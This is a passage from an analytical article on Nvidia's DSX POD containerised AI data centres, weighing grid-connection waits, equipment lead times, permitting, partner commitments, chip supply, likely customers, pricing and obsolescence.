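A container's resale price would probably fall fast. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time drops by 70–80% in two years. If resale prices followed, a container bought for $50 million would sell for $10–15 million two years later. At the same rate, GPUs that sat idle for 24 weeks before their first use would lose 24–31% of their hourly value.

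The resale value of the AI modules described here is still untested, since the oldest, in Bristol, has been running for less than three years. Bristol and Jülich each ordered a custom machine and changed the plans as they went, whereas Nvidia's partners would build the same DSX POD container over and over. Alam and colleagues found that keeping the same team from one phase to the next helped greatly, because the team could apply what it had just learned. Nvidia's partners should learn more through repetition, though their first customers will receive containers built while the partners are still learning.

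## What grid and construction data say about preparing a site

A container can't produce tokens until its site has power, however efficient the factories become. This is the main objection to Nvidia's 14-day claim, which starts counting at a prepared site. Installing in two weeks doesn't shorten a six-year wait for a grid connection. A long wait also gives a conventional builder time to finish the hall and lay the pipes before the power arrives, so a container saves less time. Where several projects need the same new substation, faster installation adds nothing to the region's computing capacity until the substation opens.

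Faster installation still matters because an owner installs computers several times over the life of one grid connection. If the connection lasts 20 years and the owner replaces the computers every five, saving 24 weeks on each of the four installations adds almost two years of output. Installation time also determines the opening date where power is already available, and a shortage of electricians and pipefitters can make installation take longer.

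### How long a connection takes

Published estimates of the wait for a grid connection differ partly because they measure different things. Some count the time from application to a binding offer, others count until power is delivered, and many cover only the most crowded district in a country. *Grids for data centres* (June 2025), by the energy research group Ember, puts the average wait at seven to ten years in Europe's established hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, with some projects waiting up to 13 years. *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* (Hale, 2026) gives a shorter figure for Europe as a whole.

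One estimate for Germany is higher. In July 2025, the Cologne energy supplier RheinEnergie put the wait there at 10 to 15 years, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Data centres in Germany planning own fossil fuel plants* (2025). At the time, the transmission grid operators, which run the high-voltage lines, still served applicants in order of arrival.

In April 2026 Germany's grid operators began ranking projects by secured land, permitting prospects, financial strength and fit with the grid. They announced the first results on 1 December. They received applications for 346 projects totaling 156 gigawatts and made offers to 54 of them, totaling 23 gigawatts, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's grid operators grant 23 GW in new connections* (2026). Data centers got 5.6 gigawatts and batteries 12.4. Twelve of the successful projects were data centers, according to *54 neue Netzanschlüsse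 im ersten Reifegradverfahren der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber vergeben* (2026), an average of about 470 megawatts each. At 110 megawatts for every 72 containers, 5.6 gigawatts would supply about 3,700 DSX PODs. Someone still has to build the lines and substations before the successful projects can receive this power.

The operators also consider how long each project will probably take, so a factory-built design might help an application a little, but it can't make up for missing land or permits. A planned AI data center in Frankfurt (Oder), on the Polish border, was still waiting for a connection to the extra-high-voltage grid in August, according to MOZ's *Rechenzentrum in Frankfurt (Oder)*. Germany's economy ministry wants a law to secure grid access for data centers and industry because batteries dominate connection requests, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to secure transmission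 grid connections for data centres and industry* (2026).

In the United Kingdom, about 140 proposed data centers could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will never build all of them, but speculative projects lengthen the queue for the others. In the Netherlands, nearly 12,000 businesses of all kinds were waiting for a grid connection in mid-2025, according to the network operators' association Netbeheer Nederland. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, almost entirely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in 2022 and expected to continue that policy until 2028. The regulator replaced that policy with new conditions in December 2025.

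Waits for power in the United States vary widely by region. Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that a new data center above 100 megawatts could wait up to seven years. Such waits usually occur because power lines take longer to build than data centers. Spencer and Singh (2025), writing for the International Energy Agency (IEA), say a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, says a data center takes one to three years, while the grid infrastructure behind it takes 5 to 15.

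### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

A developer with a connection agreement still needs a large transformer to bring the voltage down. In a survey of American orders in the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that these transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and that the largest, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares these waits with the roughly two years it takes to construct a data center building. More recently, *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (Seattle DJC, 2026) reported that an order can take more than three years.

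Shortages of parts contribute to the delay. Bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a high-voltage conductor through a transformer's metal casing, have two-year lead times, according to *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026). New transformer factories in North America should open around 2028. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate a fault, usually arrives sooner. Commonly quoted waits are nine to 18 months, though breakers for the highest voltages can take as long as a transformer.

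A DSX POD site needs all this equipment as well as rectifiers for its 800 V DC supply. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, expect the rising power of AI racks to strain the supply of power electronics, which include rectifiers. But because the POD's input is standard, an owner who knows the voltage and load can order the electrical equipment before choosing a container manufacturer. Global Data Center Hub reports that developers already order power equipment years before a project has a customer.

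The computers may also arrive late. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), lists memory and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks, alongside transformers and grid connections. Spencer and Singh expect the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least through the end of 2027. The shortage will delay both containers and conventional halls.

xAI avoided much of the wait for grid power in Memphis with gas generators, but that route has become harder. Wood Mackenzie reported six-year lead times for gas turbines in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Manufacturers can build 60 to 70 gigawatts of turbines, and orders stood at 110. A site without the grid as a backup also needs spare generators. Spencer and Singh estimate that a reliable onsite gas supply takes 30% to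 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, so a 110-megawatt site would need 143 to 187 megawatts.

### What the owner still has to build and get approved

The owner of a field of containers needs foundations, a road that can carry a crane, trenches for pipes and cables, a substation, rectifiers, dry coolers and usually backup generators. Each can require a permit. Building law usually applies to the containers too, though this varies by country.

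Germany's model building code, which the states adapt into their own laws, treats anything that rests on the ground by its own weight as a structure, so it covers a container standing on blocks. English courts look at size, permanence and physical attachment to decide whether something is a building. A loaded container of up to 30 tons, bolted down and plumbed in for years, would probably count as one.

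The United States comes closest to an exception. The International Building Code, a model code that states and cities adopt with their own changes, has had a section on shipping containers since 2021. That section exempts containers that a testing laboratory has listed as equipment, and it gives modular data centers as an example. A separate safety standard, UL 2755, covers such units. A manufacturer that certifies its DSX POD could therefore avoid a full structural review of each container, and local inspectors could treat it more like a large generator. The exemption covers only the container, so the owner still needs approval for land use, noise and everything outside it.

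Noise could be the hardest of these near homes, because every container adds a set of outdoor fans. Seventy-two equal sources are 18.6 decibels louder than one (10 × log₁₀ 72). German rules allow 40 decibels at night in a general residential area. If all the coolers were equally far from the nearest house, each container's set could contribute only about 21 decibels there, which is quieter than a whisper. Owners can meet such limits with slower fans or walls, which add cost, or with distance, which takes land.

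Fire officials will want gaps between the containers and access for fire engines. If the gaps were five meters, for example, 72 containers would cover a little under a hectare, not counting coolers and electrical equipment. The European Union also requires an environmental permit for combustion plants that can burn fuel at a rate of 50 megawatts or more. Backup generators for a 110-megawatt site would exceed that threshold, burning fuel at 275 megawatts if they were 40% efficient.

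### From application to first token

Timelines from real projects and rules can be used to estimate roughly how much of a project's total time the faster installation saves. The durations below come from different countries, so the results show proportions and don't forecast any particular site.

A grid connection for a new site takes either six years, as in Hale, or ten, the top of Ember's average range. Planning, groundwork and equipment orders all fit within that time. If a site has a connection but no large transformer, the wait for one is 128 weeks, according to Wood Mackenzie. A site that has both needs only planning permission and groundwork. England's legal time limit for deciding a major application is 13 weeks, though many decisions take longer. Groundwork takes 22 weeks, roughly the time from breaking ground to the arrival of the modules in Bristol's second phase. Nvidia gives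 installation times of 26 weeks and 2 weeks.

| Starting point | Weeks before installation | Total with six months | Total with 14 days | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site, ten-year connection | 520 | 546 | 522 | 4% |
| New site, six-year connection | 312 | 338 | 314 | 7% |
| Connected site that needs a large transformer | 128 | 154 | 130 | 16% |
| Connected site with a transformer | 35 | 61 | 37 | 39% |

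The objection therefore holds for new sites, where cutting installation time by 92% shortens the whole project by only 4% to 7%. But the owner saves the same 24 weeks in every row of the table, so the dollar savings could still be large.

A conventional builder at a new site could recover some of those weeks by installing racks before the power arrives. If half the work were complete when the power came on, the DSX POD's lead would shrink from 24 weeks to 11, but the conventional builder's GPUs would have sat idle for 13 weeks. At the rate of decline that Lockwood cites, they would lose 14–18% of their hourly value before producing anything. Quick installation lets the owner of a new site take delivery later and perhaps get newer chips.

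The time saving could be much larger at a connected site with no hall, where a conventional developer would need about 104 weeks for the building instead of 22 for groundwork. The conventional build would take 143 weeks in total and containers 37, a saving of 74%. If the 104 weeks already include fitting out the computers, the saving is 68%. Other makers' prefabricated modules could achieve much of this too. The container estimate may also be too low, since Bristol's second phase took 13 months from breaking ground to launch, more than twice the 24 weeks that the example allows for groundwork and installation.

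### Where power is already available

In November 2026, Digital Realty switched on its own underground power link to its Frankfurt campus, with a design capacity of 300 megavolt-amperes, close to 300 megawatts for this kind of load. Three data centers are running there, and the company plans 11 in total, with up to 200 megawatts of computing, according to EconoTimes' *Digital Realty Activates Frankfurt Power Link Designed for 300 MVA* (2026). The remaining eight no longer have to wait for the link, so their opening dates will depend largely on construction and installation. Containers may still be a poor fit for a city campus, because they take more land per megawatt than a building with several floors.

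Spencer and Singh note that data centers often start with oversized connections and fill up gradually, so many operators may have some unused power. But an expansion that exceeds the existing connection has to join the queue. In a study covered in BusinessGreen's *70 per cent of data centre operators claim grid access limiting expansion* (2026), most operators said grid access was limiting their expansion. In Hamburg, the network company rejects any request for more power than two electric-truck chargers need, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German grid bottlenecks growing hurdle for investment and energy transition* (2026). Tesa, which makes adhesive tape near the city, had its expansion turned down even though it already had a connection.

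Labor is a better argument for containers, because a factory can employ people far from the site. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the US construction industry would need 349,000 additional workers in 2026. The group lobbies for contractors, who benefit from a larger supply of workers, but data center builders compete with other builders for workers in the same trades. DSX POD helps less with the shortage of high-voltage electricians, because the owner still needs them for the substation.

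### Faster connections for flexible loads

Grid companies size their networks for the few hours a year when demand peaks. A data center that cuts its load in those hours can sometimes connect to a grid that has no room for it at the peak. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University report by Tyler Norris and colleagues, estimated that American power systems could supply 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity. That equals 22 hours at full power, spread over about 85 hours if the cuts are partial. The estimate covers power plants but not local bottlenecks in the lines, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a given substation has room.

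According to the IEA, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, and flexible contracts, regulatory reform and better use of existing lines could connect 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of that sooner (Particle News, *IEA says the age of electricity has arrived*). Spencer and Singh recommend "non-firm" connections, which let the grid company reduce a customer's supply at times, and faster processing for data centers that agree to cut their load. NVIDIA (2026) said in March that Emerald AI, GE Vernova, Hitachi and Siemens Energy were using its DSX architecture "to unlock grid capacity".

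Some rules and contracts already ask for flexibility, but several ask for more than software can give:

- **Netherlands:** Since 2025 the transmission operator TenneT has offered a contract that guarantees power for 85% of the hours in a year, with lower network charges. The other 15% is 1,314 hours. The longest cut in the London test lasted 10 hours and was only about 10% deep, so a DSX POD site on this contract would need batteries or generators, or would have to stop work at times.
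- **Ireland:** Under the December 2025 rules, a new data center needs generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand. DSX Flex can't replace them.
- **Texas:** A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, lets the grid operator order new loads of 75 megawatts or more to cut their use in an emergency. It makes flexibility an obligation and promises no earlier connection in return.
- **Indiana and Tennessee:** In August 2025 Google agreed with two power companies, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce machine-learning work when the grid is short. Google says such agreements help large loads connect sooner.

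Google's agreements are the closest to what DSX Flex does. If a similar deal cut the wait for a grid connection from six years to four, it would save 104 weeks, more than four times what Nvidia promises to save through faster installation. The trials in London, Phoenix and Hillsboro did not test whether a power company would connect a flexible cluster earlier.

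## What partners have committed to and what analysts expect

Other companies, not Nvidia, will build and sell DSX PODs, so Nvidia's early 2027 delivery date depends on them. 郑 reported that Huang, speaking in Berlin, called the design a transformation of the supply chain. Work that building contractors now do at the site would move to electronics manufacturers, some of which are new to selling complete data centers.

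### Who does the work and who answers for a fault

Nvidia validates the reference design, and its partners build, adapt, install and maintain the containers. A container for northern Norway may need more antifreeze and better insulation, and one for Arizona may need a connection to chillers. Each change makes the container differ more from the design Nvidia validated, so a buyer may want to ask which tests the partner repeated afterwards.

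Nvidia also leaves support to the partners, so a customer with a broken container would call the partner first. Who pays for the repair will depend on the sales contract and where the fault began. The container's manufacturer is responsible for a leaking joint inside it. If a GPU fails, the manufacturer would probably replace it and claim the cost from Nvidia. If the GPUs slow down because the site's dry coolers return water that is too warm, the owner or its contractor is responsible.

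Faults at the boundaries will cause more arguments. If a link between two containers from different manufacturers drops data, each manufacturer can blame the other, or the crew that laid the fiber. By Huang's estimate of lost revenue, a 1.4-megawatt container left idle for a week during such a dispute costs its owner about $1.1 million. An owner can reduce the risk by making one company responsible for the whole site, or by agreeing beforehand on a test for every connection.

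Buying from two partners won't protect an owner against a mistake in Nvidia's design. If the design specifies a pipe that is too narrow, every manufacturer that follows it will build the same fault into its containers. Some partners also have little money to spare for repairs. Foxconn's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, is about 6%. If it earned that margin on a $50 million container, it would keep $3 million, probably less than the cost of one of the seven racks. It will therefore want Nvidia to cover as many faults as possible.

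### What each partner has announced

ServerNews reports that Nvidia is working with 17 partners and names seven: Bull, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Eaton, Schneider Electric and Vertiv. Other launch coverage adds Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. GIGABYTE is also a partner. The table covers these eleven and DayOne, a data center company that announced its support separately.

| Company | Usual business | Announcement | Kind of commitment |
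|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Contract manufacturing of servers and racks | Containers from Houston, with deliveries in early 2027 | Named factory and date |
| Quanta, Wistron | Contract manufacturing of servers and racks | Part in the launch | Statement of support |
| GIGABYTE | Servers | Part in the launch; a page for the NVL72 rack | Statement of support; the rack is a product in its own right |
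| Dell, HPE, Lenovo | Servers and complete clusters | Part in the launch | Statement of support, with the shared early 2027 target |
| Bull | Supercomputers | Part in the launch | Statement of support, with the shared early 2027 target |
| Eaton, Schneider Electric | Electrical equipment and cooling | Part in the launch | Statement of support, with the shared early 2027 target |
| Vertiv | Power and cooling equipment | Part in the launch; OneCore Rubin DSX, from March 2026 | Statement of support; the product is for the wider DSX design |
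| DayOne | Data center development | A delivery model that will support DSX POD | Statement of support |

Foxconn has made the firmest commitment because it has named a factory and a date, so a delay would be public. Nvidia's December announcement of the Houston containers kept the early 2027 target, unchanged since Berlin. A launch partner with no product of its own risks much less, and a server maker that depends on Nvidia for chips has a good reason to appear on the list whether or not it expects many orders.

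The Houston factory is less convenient for the European customers Nvidia addressed at the launch. A container from Texas spends roughly three weeks at sea, where it faces salt air and the ship's motion in addition to the hazards of road transport. Bull, the new name of Eviden's supercomputer business, could build closer to these customers. It built JUPITER's containers in France, so it has more relevant experience than most of the partners.

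The 17 partners will probably produce fewer than 17 competing containers, because a DSX POD needs both power and cooling equipment, which Eaton, Schneider Electric and Vertiv make, and racks, which the server makers assemble. In June, four months before the launch, Tu (2026) reported in *Foxconn and Schneider Electric strike strategic partnership* that the two companies had agreed to develop a data center reference architecture together. Foxconn would contribute computing platforms, rack integration and factories, and Schneider would contribute power systems, cooling and energy management. A similar arrangement for DSX POD would put two of the 17 partners behind one product.

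The contract manufacturers have the most to gain from a larger role. *Nvidia DSX POD leads modular wave* (Tu, 2026) describes Taiwanese firms moving quickly into AI data center integration, which means combining computers, power and cooling. A company that earns a few percent on assembling servers can hope to earn more on a complete container. It would also take on work it has done less often, such as certifying a structure and sending crews abroad to maintain it.

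Vertiv, one of Nvidia's partners, sells an alternative to DSX POD called OneCore Rubin DSX, so it can profit even if customers don't adopt containers. CRN's *AI Innovation Unveiled* describes the product as scalable infrastructure for AI factories, which Vertiv developed with Nvidia and designed to work with Nvidia's site simulations. Vertiv introduced it seven months before DSX POD. Customers can choose it if they want prefabricated power and cooling but prefer to keep the computers in a hall.

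DayOne's announcement is harder to interpret. The day after the launch, the Singapore company said its "proprietary integrated delivery model" would support the reference design (DayOne, 2026). This could mean that DayOne will prepare sites for containers, build similar modules, or buy PODs for its own data centers, and only the last would be a sale. DayOne is not among the seven partners ServerNews names, but it could be one of the other ten.

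Nvidia separately lists companies that use parts of DSX OS, its software for running AI factories. They include Red Hat, Supermicro and the cloud company Vultr, according to an Nvidia press release. These companies have adopted software for tasks such as security and automatic fault detection, which does not indicate that they will build or order a container.

These announcements show that established manufacturers think DSX POD could sell. But a company can sign up before it has built a container, so the announcements aren't evidence that a loaded one can be shipped undamaged or start running in 14 days. Sun's Blackbox also had a well-known manufacturer behind it but sold slowly at first. An order with a deposit and a delivery date would be better evidence of demand, though not of performance. Neither ServerNews nor EconoTimes names a buyer in its report on the launch.

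### Whether the parts will arrive by early 2027

In Berlin, Nvidia also described how it and its suppliers plan to make more of three components. ServerNews gives these targets:

- **Substrates:** 2.5 times today's production capacity within three years. A substrate is the small circuit board that connects a chip to the larger board beneath it.
- **Advanced packaging:** an increase of more than 300% by 2028, which means more than four times today's capacity. This step joins the silicon of a GPU and its stacks of memory into one unit.
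- **Co-packaged optics:** 15 times today's output by mid-2027 and twice that by the end of 2028. These parts turn electrical signals into light right beside a network switch's chip, replacing separate plug-in modules.

The first two plans will do little for early 2027 deliveries. At a steady growth rate, substrate capacity would be only about 14% higher in March 2027 than in October 2026, and packaging capacity would be about 30% higher if its target is for the end of 2028. Even these increases overstate the help, because a GPU has to leave the packaging plant months before a customer receives it in a container, to allow time for building it into a tray and a rack, installing the rack and testing the whole unit.

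The optics target comes sooner, but it matters only to containers whose switches use co-packaged optics. Nvidia also sells switches that take plug-in modules, so a manufacturer short of co-packaged optics may be able to use those instead. Many links inside the container are short enough to use copper.

Every packaged GPU needs a substrate, and newer GPUs tend to need larger ones. If packaging capacity quadruples by 2028 while substrate capacity takes until late 2029 to reach 2.5 times its present level, substrates could become the new bottleneck. The gap may be smaller than it looks if suppliers have spare substrate capacity today or if the two figures cover different groups of factories.

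None of these plans covers high-bandwidth memory, and the shortage of it could hold up Rubin GPUs however many substrates the factories have.

Any delay is more likely to come from the containers, which are new, than from the chips or racks. A 100-megawatt site with 72 containers would use about 36,300 GPUs, around 1% of the several million data center GPUs Nvidia sells each year. Nvidia can supply that many if it wants the launch to succeed, though another customer would then wait longer. The racks already exist, at Nscale for example, and Google Cloud planned to start renting out NVL72 capacity in November, according to ServerNews.

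Nvidia's target is also easy to meet. "Early 2027" could reasonably mean any time up to the end of April, and a single container from one manufacturer would count as the start of deliveries. The supply plans will matter much more for delivering hundreds of containers in 2028 than for meeting this target.

### Which customers Nvidia and IDC expect

Nvidia says DSX POD is for organizations that want to bring hundreds of megawatts into service quickly. According to ServerNews, analysts at the market research company IDC consider the design suitable for different uses: sovereign projects that need physically isolated hardware, small AI projects with specialized tasks, and edge sites that need a complete computing system. In a sovereign project, a government or national company keeps its data and computers under its own control.

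The difference greatly affects sales. The table uses 1.4 megawatts per container and Huang's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt for the whole AI factory. The project sizes are illustrative.

| Project | Computing load | Containers | GPUs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI factory, as Nvidia expects | 300 MW | 215 | 108,360 | $15 billion |
| National AI center on an isolated site | 10 MW | 8 | 4,032 | $500 million |
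| Specialized project or edge site | 1.4 MW | 1 | 504 | $70 million |

One customer of the first kind would buy as many containers as 27 national centers or 215 single-container sites. If IDC is right, partners will need many more sales teams, permits and maintenance visits for the same revenue. Each small site also needs its own rectifier, dry coolers and backup power, and probably its own spare equipment, which a large site could share among many containers.

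Small sites have practical advantages. A crew can more easily finish one container than 215 within 14 days, and no fiber has to run to a neighboring container. A connection of about two megawatts usually needs no new transmission line, so the wait can be far shorter than for a 300-megawatt site. But a power grid as full as Hamburg's might not have capacity for even one container.

But one container holds a lot of computing power for an edge site. In the Nscale test, each GPU processed about 8,400 tokens a second. At that rate, the 504 GPUs in a POD would process 4.2 million tokens a second, enough to generate 50 a second for each of 85,000 people at once. The rate depends on the model and may include the text users send as well as the answers they get. Even a tenth of that capacity would be more than almost any factory or hospital needs. The likely buyers for edge sites are national research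 centers, armed forces, large banks and telephone companies.

Buyers also have alternatives. Chang finds that DSX POD and the modules from Microsoft and Amazon differ in computing architecture, power needs and target market. If IDC is right about edge customers, however, the markets overlap, and Nvidia's partners would have to persuade buyers that a smaller module isn't enough.

Even if a government puts a container on a military base, disconnects it from the internet and controls who enters, it still depends on an American company for replacement chips and software updates, and on Washington not restricting exports. The French state agreed in 2025 to buy the business that is now Bull, so a French ministry could buy its container from a national manufacturer, but the container would have the same GPUs as Dell's.

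Nvidia and IDC could both be right, because Nvidia describes the customers who would bring in the most money and IDC describes those for whom a container has the clearest advantage over a data hall. A company that buys 300 megawatts can often hire its own construction crews, as xAI did, but a ministry that needs eight containers usually can't. The first orders may therefore come from small sites, even if large ones later account for most sales.

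### Price, dependence and obsolescence

Nvidia announced DSX POD without a price because each partner will set its own. Nvidia says customers will start earning sooner, and Patrizio adds that the company is positioning the POD as a turnkey product, one that works as soon as the customer connects it. Until a manufacturer names a price, customers can't compare the cost of a POD with that of a conventional hall or tell whether the earlier start is worth the extra cost.

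Besides the container, the owner also pays for site preparation, storage, transport, insurance and a maintenance contract. Software can be another large expense. Nvidia has listed its AI Enterprise package at $4,500 per GPU per year, which would come to about $2.3 million a year for a container. Large customers negotiate discounts, and some run their own software, so two quotations for identical hardware could differ by millions of dollars.

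Competition among the partners should bring prices down, but only for part of the product. Huang told investors in August 2025 that about $35 billion of the $50–60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI factory went to Nvidia. If the split is similar for DSX PODs, the partners compete over the remaining 30–40%. A manufacturer that charged 10% less for that portion would lower the customer's total price by only 3–4%.

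This is also the main reason for concern about dependence on one supplier. A customer can choose between Foxconn and HPE, but every POD contains Nvidia's GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches in a layout made for them. Nvidia responds that customers can choose among 17 partners and that it still supports conventional construction. Both are true, but customers use Nvidia's chips either way. The site is less dependent on Nvidia, because another chip maker's container could use the same foundations and substation, and perhaps the rectifiers and dry coolers too, if it accepted 800 V DC and warm water.

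The GPUs will also age quickly. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap put Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, in the second half of 2027. On that schedule, a container delivered in March 2027 would have Nvidia's newest GPUs for less than a year. Vera Rubin racks in a conventional hall would age just as fast, but their owner could replace them one row at a time.

Nvidia has been trying to persuade investors to see such equipment as a long-term asset. In August, *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) reported a $500 billion capital initiative and the company's new argument that computing is infrastructure. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that sum would pay for 10 gigawatts, or about 7,100 containers' worth of computing. The initiative is older than DSX POD and concerns AI factories in general, but a standard container might suit it well. A lender can value a standard product more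 easily than a custom building, and can at least try to move it if the borrower stops paying.

Computers lose value quickly even when they are financed as infrastructure. If an owner borrowed the full $70 million for one container and its share of the site at 8% interest, the annual payments would be $17.5 million on a five-year loan and $10.4 million on a ten-year loan, a term more common for infrastructure. After two years, the owner with the ten-year loan would still owe about $60 million, while the equipment would be worth $14–21 million at the rate of decline that Lockwood cites. The foundations and electrical equipment keep their value better, which narrows the gap a little. The longer loan therefore moves much of the risk of obsolescence to the lender.

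### Nvidia's investments in its European customers

By Tsai's count, Nvidia has committed nearly $10 billion to Europe's technology sector, and some of that money can return as orders. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia said it would invest £500 million in the cloud company Nscale. When such a company spends Nvidia's investment on an AI factory, 60–70 cents of each dollar go back to Nvidia as revenue, by Huang's figures. At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia earns back roughly half of each dollar invested as gross profit and still owns the shares.

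The direct effect on demand for containers is limited. Even if European companies spent the whole $10 billion on AI factories, it would pay for only about 200 megawatts, or 143 containers. Much of it will go elsewhere, because Nvidia also invests in companies that write software, build robots or make telephone equipment, such as Nokia. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to buy $1 billion of Nokia's shares. The indirect effect could be larger, since a company with Nvidia among its shareholders may find it easier to borrow. If lenders put up $2 for every $1 from Nvidia, the $10 billion would support about 600 megawatts.

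These ties affect how much an early order would show about the market. If Nscale bought the first European DSX POD, the order would be real and a useful test of the hardware, but Nvidia would have helped pay for it. An order from a bank or government without Nvidia's investment would be better evidence that customers want containers at full price.
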